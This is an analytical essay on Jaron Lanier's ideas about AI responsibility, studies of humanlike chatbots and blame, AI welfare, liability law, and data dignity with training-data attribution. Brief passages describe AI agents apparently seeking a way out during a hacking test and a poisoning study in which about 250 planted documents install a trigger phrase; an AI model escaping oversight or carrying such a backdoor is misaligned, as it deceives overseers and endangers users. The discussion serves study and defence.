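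Lanier's premise is too strong, because courts already hold companies responsible, and a company isn't a human being. But companies own property that a court can take, and they have directors who can lose their jobs. If a legislature made an AI system a legal person with $1 million of its own, and the system caused $10 million of damage, its victims would be $9 million short unless they could also sue the developer. Developers would have a reason to put their riskiest systems into poorly funded legal persons. This is a good argument for Lanier's conclusion, and it doesn't depend on any view about what is real.

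Lanier's view of AI as a collaboration does little to identify who is responsible, because the people whose writing went into a chatbot do not control it. If responsibility followed contribution, it would be spread so thinly that nobody would feel it. Responsibility has to follow control, so it falls on the company and sometimes on the user.

### Do people trust a humanlike chatbot more?

Lanier worries, in part, that people will rely too heavily on a machine that seems human. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested this with 2,400 people in six countries. Each participant chatted for about four minutes, mostly about everyday subjects such as food, with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response time, wrote informally and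 showed warmth. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. All participants knew they were talking to a machine.

The researchers measured trust with a game in which participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, with real rewards at stake. The humanlike design made almost no difference to trust. The effect was 0.002 standard deviations, and the data were precise enough to rule out one as large as 0.2, which researchers usually call small. The design did make people send more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations, which served a company's interest in holding attention.

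The averages don't show some differences between countries. Brazilian participants said they trusted the more humanlike chatbot more. Japanese participants trusted AI less after using a version that looked and typed like a person but did not act warmly. These results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots. They warn that the overall result may not apply to people seeking medical advice or comfort in a crisis.

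*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment on AI that helps people make decisions. Adding humanlike features made the system seem more human but did not directly change trust. People who saw the system as more human did trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Seeing a machine as human may lead people to trust it, or people who already like a machine may be more likely to see it as human. A company that adds a name and a friendly tone therefore can't count on gaining trust, but it may gain some from users who respond strongly to those features.

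### Who gets the blame when something goes wrong?

If people treat AI as a being, onlookers may blame the company less, or users may feel less responsible for work they did with AI. *Owning what one did not make*, an article about creative work, distinguishes feeling responsible from having assigned duties, which remain whatever the person feels. A publisher who thinks of a chatbot as the real author still has to check the book. The experiments below measure only how onlookers assign blame.

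Studies agree fairly well that people blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites earlier work in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants who were told that the AI was itself an artist gave it more responsibility than those who were told that a human artist had used it as a tool. But Lanier's fear concerns the makers, and people can blame a machine more without blaming its makers any less.

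Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version treated the program as an agent, saying that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. The other presented the program as something the company had built, which generated the recommendation. In the researchers' statistical model, students who read the first version held the company less responsible (p = 0.036).

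In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) presented some participants with stories about an AI that had a personality. In one experiment, 101 people considered a story in which an AI meant to screen videos for children showed violent ones to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. Participants divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, the company and three other parties. In an earlier experiment with different stories, 163 participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7.

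| Experiment | Blame on the AI: agent / plain | Blame on the company: agent / plain |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor, scale to 100 | 49.9 / 49.1 | 72.1 / 69.3 |
| Joo, separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 3.03 / 2.36 | 6.04 / 5.63 |
| Joo, shares of 100 percent | 10.2 / 5.8 | 23.2 / 29.5 |

The last row is the only one in which the company's average blame falls when the AI seems more like an agent. The design of that experiment partly forced the result, because the shares had to add up to 100 and the extra 4.4 points for Tony had to come from the humans. Joo had not predicted which of the humans would receive less blame, and the company's reduction, about a third of a standard deviation, only just reached significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.045). In the other two rows, the company received slightly more blame in the agent version. Petersen and Almor argue that averages summarize their data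 poorly because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, but an effect that appears in a statistical model and not in the averages still needs to be repeated with a larger group.

Joo collected her data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In every condition, people blamed the company far more than the AI. Her work supports Lanier best when people must divide a fixed amount of blame. Juries in many American states do this when they allocate fault by percentage, so it matters whether they may assign a share to an AI system.

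A real case in her introduction suggests that people may be able to blame an algorithm without treating it as a being. In December 2020, the leaders of Stanford's medical centre left nearly all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of the first round of Covid vaccinations, and attributed this to a "very complex" algorithm. Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". To use the algorithm as an excuse, the leaders only had to make it sound too complicated for anyone to have foreseen what it would do.

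### Why an agent may need more supervision than a tool

In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal, such as a tiger, is liable for the injuries it causes even if the keeper was careful, because the animal may act on its own aims. Someone who sells a hammer has much weaker duties to the people its buyer might hit. If an AI agent is more like a tiger than a hammer, describing it as an agent should increase its owner's duties.

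Chan and colleagues (2023) apply this thinking to software in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and consider a system more agentic if its designers give it a task without specifying how to do it, if it affects the world without a person stepping in, if it pursues a goal, and if it plans over a long period. They stress that recognising agency in this sense does not remove or shift human responsibility. They use the word to draw attention to systems that people do not fully control.

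An operator who lets an AI agent choose its own methods should test for methods nobody wanted, and one whose agent acts directly should require a person's approval before it deletes files or spends money. Neither precaution assumes that the agent has an inner life. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within objectives that people set. Even if they are right, an operator still needs to limit what an agent can access.

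By contrast, calling AI a tool can excuse neglect. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue despite an alert. Anyone who expected the agents to look for a way out would have had more reason to stop the test. A toolmaker can also blame the user. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death by arguing that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death.

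However, the safety researchers' argument depends on which kind of agent people have in mind. Employees are agents, and their employers usually answer for what they do at work, but an employer may escape liability if the employee was pursuing a purpose unconnected with the job. A tiger's keeper cannot make that excuse, but a company could make it for an AI agent that ignored its instructions. The agent's independence would then protect the company, as Lanier fears. Lanier's rule, that a human must answer "however autonomous" the system is, removes the excuse, and a safety researcher can accept the rule while calling the system an agent.

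### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, holds a view close to that of Lanier, who also works for Microsoft. In his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025), he saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious. But he thought developers could soon build one that seemed conscious by combining fluent language, a memory of past conversations, a personality and claims about its own experience. He feared that many users would then believe it was conscious and campaign for AI rights or even citizenship. He wants companies to avoid building such systems and to stop their products from claiming feelings.

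Users may see a mind even in a chatbot that follows Lanier's advice. In a survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues forbade their chatbot to claim emotions or a body, but 75 percent of participants still rated it as conscious to some degree. When the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. Most mentioned things like conversational flow and reply speed. The rating question may therefore have suggested the idea to them. In the later experiment, making the chatbot warmer and more humanlike did not change how conscious people thought it was. A companion that someone talks to every night for a year could have a stronger effect than a short chat about food.

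*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* offers two design principles that clarify what Suleyman is assuming. Developers should build AI systems that provoke reactions matching their real moral status, and they should avoid building systems whose status is unclear. Suleyman's proposal satisfies the first principle if the systems have no experience. If one did, training it to deny having feelings would lead users to underestimate its moral status and make its statements useless as evidence of what it feels.

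### Could an AI system deserve moral consideration?

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems have a realistic chance of being conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future, and that either might be enough for their interests to matter morally. They do not claim that any present system qualifies, but they ask companies to acknowledge the issue, begin assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with an appropriate level of concern. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman likewise allow that some digital minds might have claims to moral or political status, but they warn against simply applying human rules to them. Giving each copy a vote, for example, would hardly work for a program that could copy itself a million times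 overnight.

Lanier's practical case for placing faith in people rather than machines is a partial answer, because it gives a reason not to grant machines rights that would endanger people, such as a right never to be switched off. Most people would agree with him that a government forced to choose should put a person's life before the uncertain interests of a program.

But he cannot use the same argument to show that the program has no interests. A farmer could find it equally practical to believe that pigs feel nothing. Long, Sebo and colleagues start from the uncertainty about other minds that Lanier insists on, and people have some reason to care for a being that might suffer even if they can't be sure it does. The faith argument also doesn't cover their claim that robust agency might matter morally without any inner experience. And some precautions inconvenience people very little. In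 August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, and a person whose conversation is ended can start another.

Moral consideration is also separate from responsibility. A baby deserves care but is responsible for nothing, and a company can be responsible for a disaster even though it has no feelings. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that people who created an AI with humanlike moral status would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. On that view, seeing the system as a being would add to its makers' duties, because they would owe something to the system as well as to anyone it harmed.

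The two kinds of duty could still conflict. A developer who thought retraining a model might wrong it could hesitate to correct dangerous behaviour. Lanier would say people should come first. His faith argument is most useful in such a case, though it gives no guidance on how much harm to a possible mind would be too much.

### How the law assigns responsibility

Courts and legislatures have mostly reached Lanier's conclusion without settling what AI is. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, the airline made the excuse Lanier fears, arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

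California has gone further by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, since 1 January 2026, that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it. The rule leaves open whether the system is autonomous, so a judge could apply it in the same way whether they agreed with Goertzel or Lanier.

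Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. In Ohio, a bill introduced in September 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying or owning property, and make their owners or users responsible for harm. Developers would be liable mainly for defects. The bill thus rejects treating AI as a being but places much of the responsibility on users, who may know far less than the developer about what the system can do.

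Product-liability law can hold an AI's developer responsible. A European Union directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product and lets an injured person claim for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. United States law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against Character.AI over Sewell Setzer's death proceed where they concerned the app's design. At that stage, she declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the constitution. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will decide in that case whether a chatbot's words are a product, speech or both.

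Some governments have made rules specifically for companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start and every three hours of continued use. Operators must also have procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires disclosure where a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, a published procedure for suicidal users, and a reminder every three hours to users the operator knows are minors. People injured by a violation can sue. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 was stricter than either American law, requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over the conversation if a user threatened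 suicide.

Lanier would presumably welcome the reminders, since they contradict the idea that the user has found a new kind of friend. But people in the experiments on flattery and on humanlike design knew, or had been told, that they were using AI, and many were still swayed by it or saw a mind in it. The duty to respond to a suicidal user will probably matter more, because it requires the company to act whatever the user believes about the chatbot.

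## Data dignity: tracing AI output to people and paying them

Lanier's own remedy, data dignity, starts with the people whose work went into an AI system, whereas the new chatbot laws deal with what a system does to its users. People who want to be known for what they made would get credit, according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting industry site. In the versions that include payment, technology companies would charge fees for their part in the exchange. Lanier expects data dignity to make AI fairer and safer, and deception harder. Much of that depends on whether engineers can find out whose work shaped a given answer.

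### From micropayments to data unions

Lanier proposed an early version of data dignity in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Klimes, in *A constructive critique of data as labor*, describes it as a system inspired by the hypertext pioneer Ted Nelson, in which very small online payments would compensate people directly for the value their data created.

One objection is that users already get something back, because search engines and social networks are free. In his 2014 talk, Lanier replied that a civilization needs "formal economic benefit" as well as the informal kind, and said this is the difference between a city and a slum. A photographer who is losing work may find free maps useful, but he still needs money for rent.

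Lanier and Weyl developed the idea with three other researchers in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). They argued that treating data as free gives users less reason to produce good data and shares the gains unequally. They blamed "data monopsonists", companies that dominate the buying of data as a monopolist dominates selling. A user who withholds her data loses the service but has little effect on the company. Workers facing a single large employer have the same problem, and the researchers suggested similar remedies: competition, regulation and a data labour movement.

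In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, a 2018 article in Harvard Business Review, Lanier and Weyl described a body that could do the bargaining, which they called a "mediator of individual data", or MID. A blog post, *Introducing mediators of individual data*, quotes their definition of a MID as a group of volunteers that has its own rules and represents its members. In a later article for the *Atlantic*, Lanier compared such groups to microlending circles, whose members share responsibility for a loan. He thought GitHub, where programmers publish code together, and some of the smaller Reddit forums already worked a little like this.

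Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* imagines a law under which such coalitions have millions of members, who can vote on decisions or leave for a rival. In this scenario, if a coalition fails to agree terms with the messaging service Slack, its members can lose access to Slack. A coalition has power only if it can refuse a deal, but refusing would mean its members have to give up services they use every day.

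In the version for AI, Lanier would at first pay only the contributors whose work is most distinctive and influential, leaving out the billions who supply ordinary posts and pictures. Unions, guilds and professional groups might bring in more of them later. He argues that AI companies would benefit too, because payment would give people a reason to supply the good new data their models need. In the May 2026 interview behind Existential Hope's *The best AI future nobody is talking about*, he called universal basic income unstable and preferred an economy in which people earn from what they contribute to AI. He hopes for "new classes of creative people instead of new classes of obsolete people".

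### Measuring one document's contribution

Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. The estimate depends on what "contributed" means, even when a developer has only three documents. Suppose documents A and B are near-duplicates, and C is different. These invented figures give the value of a model trained on each combination.

| Documents used | Value of the model |
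|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C | 30 |
| B and C | 30 |
| A, B and C | 32 |

The simplest method is leave-one-out, in which the developer removes one document, retrains the model and records how much value it loses. Removing A lowers the value from 32 to 30, so A scores 2. B also scores 2. Removing C lowers the value from 32 to 12, so C scores 20. The scores total 24, leaving 8 of the 32 unassigned. A and B score low because each can replace the other. If B's owner withdrew it, A's score would rise from 2 to 30, even though A had not changed.

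The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised another method in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. To apply it, the developer adds the documents one at a time, credits each with the value it contributes, and averages each document's credit over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | 20 |
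| B, C, A | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 9.33 | 9.33 | 13.33 |

The Shapley values add up to 32, so they divide the whole value among the documents. They seem fairer to A and B, but leave-one-out better describes what a company would lose if one owner withdrew. A company that wanted to pay as little as possible would prefer leave-one-out, while the owners of common material would prefer Shapley, and mathematics alone cannot determine which method is right.

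Neither calculation is practical for a large model. Leave-one-out requires a new training run for every document. Exact Shapley values require one for every combination of documents, which means seven runs for three and more than a billion for 30.

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out result without retraining. For a training example *z* and an answer *z′*, the formula is:

I(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

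L is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. ∇L(*z*) measures how the penalty on the training example *z* would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers moved slightly, and ∇L(*z′*) does the same for the answer. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average penalty curves around the trained model, which determines how far the numbers would move if *z* were removed from the training data. A positive result means that removing *z* would raise the penalty on the answer, so *z* helped produce the answer.

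The formula is easy to check on a model with a single adjustable number. Suppose the model learns that number from 100 measurements and the penalty is half the squared error, so the best number is their average, 50. One of the measurements is 70, and we want to know how much it helped the model predict a new value of 60. For this penalty H is 1, so the influence is (50 − 60) × (50 − 70) = 200. Dividing by the 100 measurements gives a predicted rise of 2 in the penalty if the developer removes the 70. Actually removing it lowers the average to about 49.8 and raises the penalty by 2.04, which is very close to the estimate.

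The calculation is much harder for a language model. For a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, H has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the penalty, but developers rarely train large models for that long.

### How well attribution works

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on models small enough to retrain. They trained two models, one with and one without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or named both halves of a fact. They then focused on cases that only the first model got right. The removed sentences presumably taught it to get those cases right, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

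The results varied greatly. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30 percent, while a keyword search reached 100 percent. For facts, the best result was 35 percent. In these tests the researchers could compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which an auditor examining a chatbot's answer usually can't do.

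The errors also make it hard to say whom a company should pay. When the model trained on Wikipedia answered a question linking two names, such as Paris and France, only 19 percent of the highest-ranked sentences contained both. Another 66 percent contained just one, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues don't think all of these were mistakes, because a model can learn something from every mention of a city. If so, the model learned the capital of France partly from everyone who mentioned Paris, and it would be unfair to pay only a few of them.

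Their largest model learned from 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas commercial models learn from trillions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Influence scores can also change when developers retrain the same model with a different random starting point, so a writer's pay might depend partly on luck.

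Checking the scores takes a lot of computing. The experiments in *Under the Influence* took 1,730 hours on graphics processors, including failed runs, and the retraining needed to check attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700. An AI company could easily supply either amount, but a popular chatbot gives an enormous number of answers every day, and each would need its own search of the training text. Disputes would also be hard to settle. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

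Lanier has worked on the problem himself. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided the difficulty of widely known facts by having language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist. They then trained nine openly available models on these articles. When one of these models answered a question about an article, an attribution program had to find that article. The collection included decoys that kept an article's subject and style but left out or changed the fact in question.

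For plain questions, the researchers' best program placed a true source among its top ten results 77 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the best conventional text search. Averaged across five ways of asking, the rates were 52 and 37 percent. When the researchers asked indirectly, their program succeeded only 18 percent of the time.

This is a clear improvement over text search, but the test was much easier than real conditions because the program searched thousands of documents instead of billions and had been trained on correct answers from other articles in the collection. A top-ten list is also a poor basis for payment. If a company divided a fee equally among ten documents and only one was the source, 90 percent of the money would go to the wrong people. Li and colleagues offer the program as an aid for human auditors and warn against treating a high rank as proof that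 a document caused an answer.

According to ITdaily's *Microsoft Aims to Acknowledge Relevant AI Training Data in Responses*, Microsoft has also looked for researchers to try a different approach, training models so that the effect of each source stays visible afterwards. *DataDignity* may not have come from that project, since its program ranks documents for a model that has already finished training. ITdaily cautioned that the project might not produce a workable solution, and it is unclear what came of it.

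*DebugLM* (2026) describes a method closer to the one Microsoft wanted. Developers tag bodies of text during training, and the model learns to report the tag of the text an answer draws on. This could suit a newspaper with a large archive better than a person with a few hundred posts, and it cannot trace answers from models already trained without tags.

### Tracing harmful text and switching it off

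Lanier also wants attribution for safety. He claims that developers can turn off the influence of malicious or incompetent sources. This claim is strongest when they remove the text before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the text they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on that subject but about as well on others. They were also resistant to further training, on up to 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing material.

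This supports Lanier's advice to pay attention to training data, but the researchers didn't need to trace which author had influenced which answer. They chose a subject and removed whatever matched it. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a chatbot that can search the web might find and use what its developers took out.

Filtering is less reliable when the knowledge is spread thinly. *Under the Influence* removed the sentences behind facts that the Wikipedia model had gotten right, and the model then got 261 of those facts wrong. But it also got other questions right for the first time, apparently because the filtering had removed some plausible wrong answers too, so its score on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent.

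Poisoning, where someone plants harmful text for a model to learn from, is a harder test. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. The same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one had learned from over 20 times as much text.

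Lanier can fairly say that this makes the origin of training data very important. But attribution starts from an output, and a poisoned model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. The planted documents can also mask each other's influence, as A and B did in the example. If 250 are enough and an attacker plants 500, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each would have a leave-one-out score near zero. Developers would do better to check who supplied the text before training on it, and a record of contributors would help with that.

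Removing a document's influence after training is harder still. The only certain method is to retrain the model without it, which could be very expensive for a leading model. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" material more cheaply, but the results can be fragile. In a 2024 study co-written by Xiaomin Li, the first author of *DataDignity*, models that had apparently forgotten most of the chosen material recovered much of it when the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. If a behaviour came from rewards during reinforcement learning, the documents may not be its main cause.

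### Several checks instead of one

In May 2026, Lanier proposed an approach to AI safety that does not require perfect attribution. Existential Hope says only that it is practical and inspired by multi-factor authentication, which works because a thief who has a password probably lacks the code sent to the owner's phone. The natural way to apply the idea to AI is to allow a risky request only if it passes several different checks. One check could cover the wording and another the documents that most influenced the answer, which would fit Lanier's example of bomb-making instructions disguised as a cake recipe.

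In the *DataDignity* experiments, the best program failed to find the source for about 38 percent of questions posed as role play and 82 percent of indirect questions. If the wording filter missed 10 percent of dangerous requests, a provenance check failed at the role-play rate, and the two checks failed independently, only about 3.8 percent of those requests would get past both. At the indirect-question rate, 8.2 percent would.

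The checks may not fail independently, though. A request vague enough to get past the filter may also hide the source. In the worst case, everything that passes the first check also passes the second, and the rate stays at 10 percent. Two checks built on the same language model would be especially likely to share weaknesses. Still, the proposal is sensible engineering, and developers could adopt it without paying contributors or agreeing that AI is a collaboration.

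### What a contributor might earn

If an AI company with revenue of $65 billion a year paid 10 percent of it to the people behind its data, one billion people sharing that $6.5 billion equally would each get $6.50. Ten such companies would pay each person $65 a year, which would be welcome but not enough to live on.

Lanier answers that payments need not be equal. If half the money went to a million people with rare and useful work, they would get $3,250 each and everyone else would get about $3.25. Specialists might find their payment worthwhile, but the scheme would do little for most people whose jobs AI threatened. Klimes, who sympathizes with the idea, lists inequality among its problems.

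Most contributions are worth so little because a company can do without any one of them. Collective bargaining is a good way to address this, as the three documents show. A and B each have a leave-one-out score of 2. But if their owners jointly threaten to withdraw both, the company risks being left with only C, which would reduce the value of its model from 32 to zero. The owners of interchangeable material gain the most by combining, because until they do, the company can turn down any one of them and use another's material instead.

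A strike works only if the union includes nearly everyone who could supply a substitute. A company can withstand a strike by novelists if it can use old books, other novelists' work or text that a model wrote. It can also keep running a model it has already trained. Strikers would therefore have more power over news and new research than over old fiction and common knowledge.

Payment would also attract cheats. Suppose two people hold the same fact, worth 10 to a model, and Shapley's method gives them 5 each. If one posts a second copy under a false name, each of the three copies earns 3.33, and the cheat collects 6.67. Some influence methods give extra weight to very short texts, so people might publish millions of short texts such as datelines. A MID could expel members who cheated, but it would first have to identify them.

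Lanier accepts some loss of anonymity. In Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a podcast with Weyl and their colleague Taylor Black, he said that anonymity can help, as in secret ballots, but that hiding contributors as a general rule gives power to whoever owns the computer. This is a reasonable point about Wikipedia's influence on AI, but a dissident or a patient in a medical forum may care more about staying anonymous than about receiving a small payment.

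Much data also belongs to no single person. A photograph may show five friends, a message thread has at least two writers, and a person's genetic data reveals something about their relatives. If one friend sells the photograph, the others lose privacy whether or not they agreed. The economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues have shown that this overlap can also lower the price of data, because a company that has learned about someone from her friends will pay her less for her own data. A MID could handle this if all five friends belonged to it, but they might well belong to five different ones.

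### What AI companies have paid

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered nearly half a million works at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees, and authors and publishers often share the money. The amount per work is more than 450 times the $6.50 in the illustration.

Anthropic paid the authors because of how it had acquired their books, not because they had proved their influence on Claude. A judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A famous novel and an obscure manual brought the same basic sum, so the payments did not require an influence function. The case shows that a lawsuit can get creators substantial money from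 an AI company, but the payment was for past conduct and does not give them a yearly income.

Licences come closer to data dignity. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which a technology company would pay a fixed $5,000 per book to train on it for three years, with half going to the author. Authors could refuse. Windows Central's *Microsoft's new 'Publisher Content Marketplace' looks to compensate AI content creators* describes a Microsoft plan to pay publishers whose material AI uses, beginning with a small group. Neowin's *Microsoft is reportedly building an AI marketplace to pay publishers for content* discusses the plan in the context of lawsuits over training data, including the *New York Times*'s suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Fear of losing in court may have encouraged such deals as much as any theory of data dignity did.

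Payment is also technically simpler when a chatbot looks something up. If it opens a newspaper article while answering a question, the software can record which article and the company can pay a fee. These fees wouldn't cover what the model learned in training, but a market for them could grow long before output can be reliably attributed to training data.

Buyers in these markets have so far mostly paid the owners of large collections, who are not always the people who did the work. In early 2024, Reuters reported that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit then had about 73 million daily users, so an equal split would have given each of them 82 cents a year, but they got nothing because the contract was with Reddit. Lanier's MIDs are meant to correct this imbalance, but none bargains for internet users on a similar scale.

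### Would payment reduce manipulation?

Even if engineers solved attribution and every contributor received a fair share, the company would still choose its chatbot's goals. If it made money by keeping people talking or selling influence over them, paying contributors would raise its costs without changing those goals.

Paying contributors by use could make matters worse, because they would benefit from more use even when it harmed the user. A novelist who earns a fee whenever a companion chatbot draws on her love scenes will earn more if lonely users talk to it all night. Video sites already share advertising money with video makers, which gives many of them a similar reason to chase attention.

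Lanier and Weyl originally wrote about services funded by advertising. If people charged for their data, companies would probably have to charge for services too, and would depend less on advertisers. This is the best economic argument that data dignity would reduce manipulation. But the benefit comes from replacing advertising with fees. A company could do that without tracing anything, and it would still have a reason to encourage dependence.

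A MID could bargain over more than money. Its members might refuse to let a company use their writing in an AI companion for children, or demand that outside researchers be able to audit the product. Lanier also expects groups that share responsibility to police themselves. But contributors and users are different people with different interests. A union of screenwriters would bargain for screenwriters, and it might accept a higher fee in place of a safeguard for the children who use the product.

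Crediting the people behind AI output may do more against deception than paying them. Lanier's example, as NAB Amplify reports it, is an enemy who sends people convincing fake videos of their relatives being tortured. He thinks such material causes chaos because it arrives with no record of its origin, and that digital information needs context. However, a parent who knew whose pictures trained the video generator still would not know who made the video. The parent would need a record of that particular file, which an attacker would leave out. The missing record would be a useful warning only if nearly all genuine videos carried one.

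Lanier's better model for ordinary answers is the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary. In the Beauty at Work conversation, he said that each generation's comments have their own place on the page, so readers can see that different people are speaking across the centuries. He contrasted this with Wikipedia, which blends its contributors into one voice that seems to come from nowhere. A chatbot that showed three named writers disagreeing would be harder to mistake for an objective judge. That matters because the experiments on flattery found that people who considered their adviser objective were more easily swayed.

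That display would have to name the right people. On average, the best program in the *DataDignity* tests failed to put a true source in its top ten for almost half of the questions. If a chatbot credited a respected doctor with advice she never gave, users might trust the advice more than if it had no name attached.
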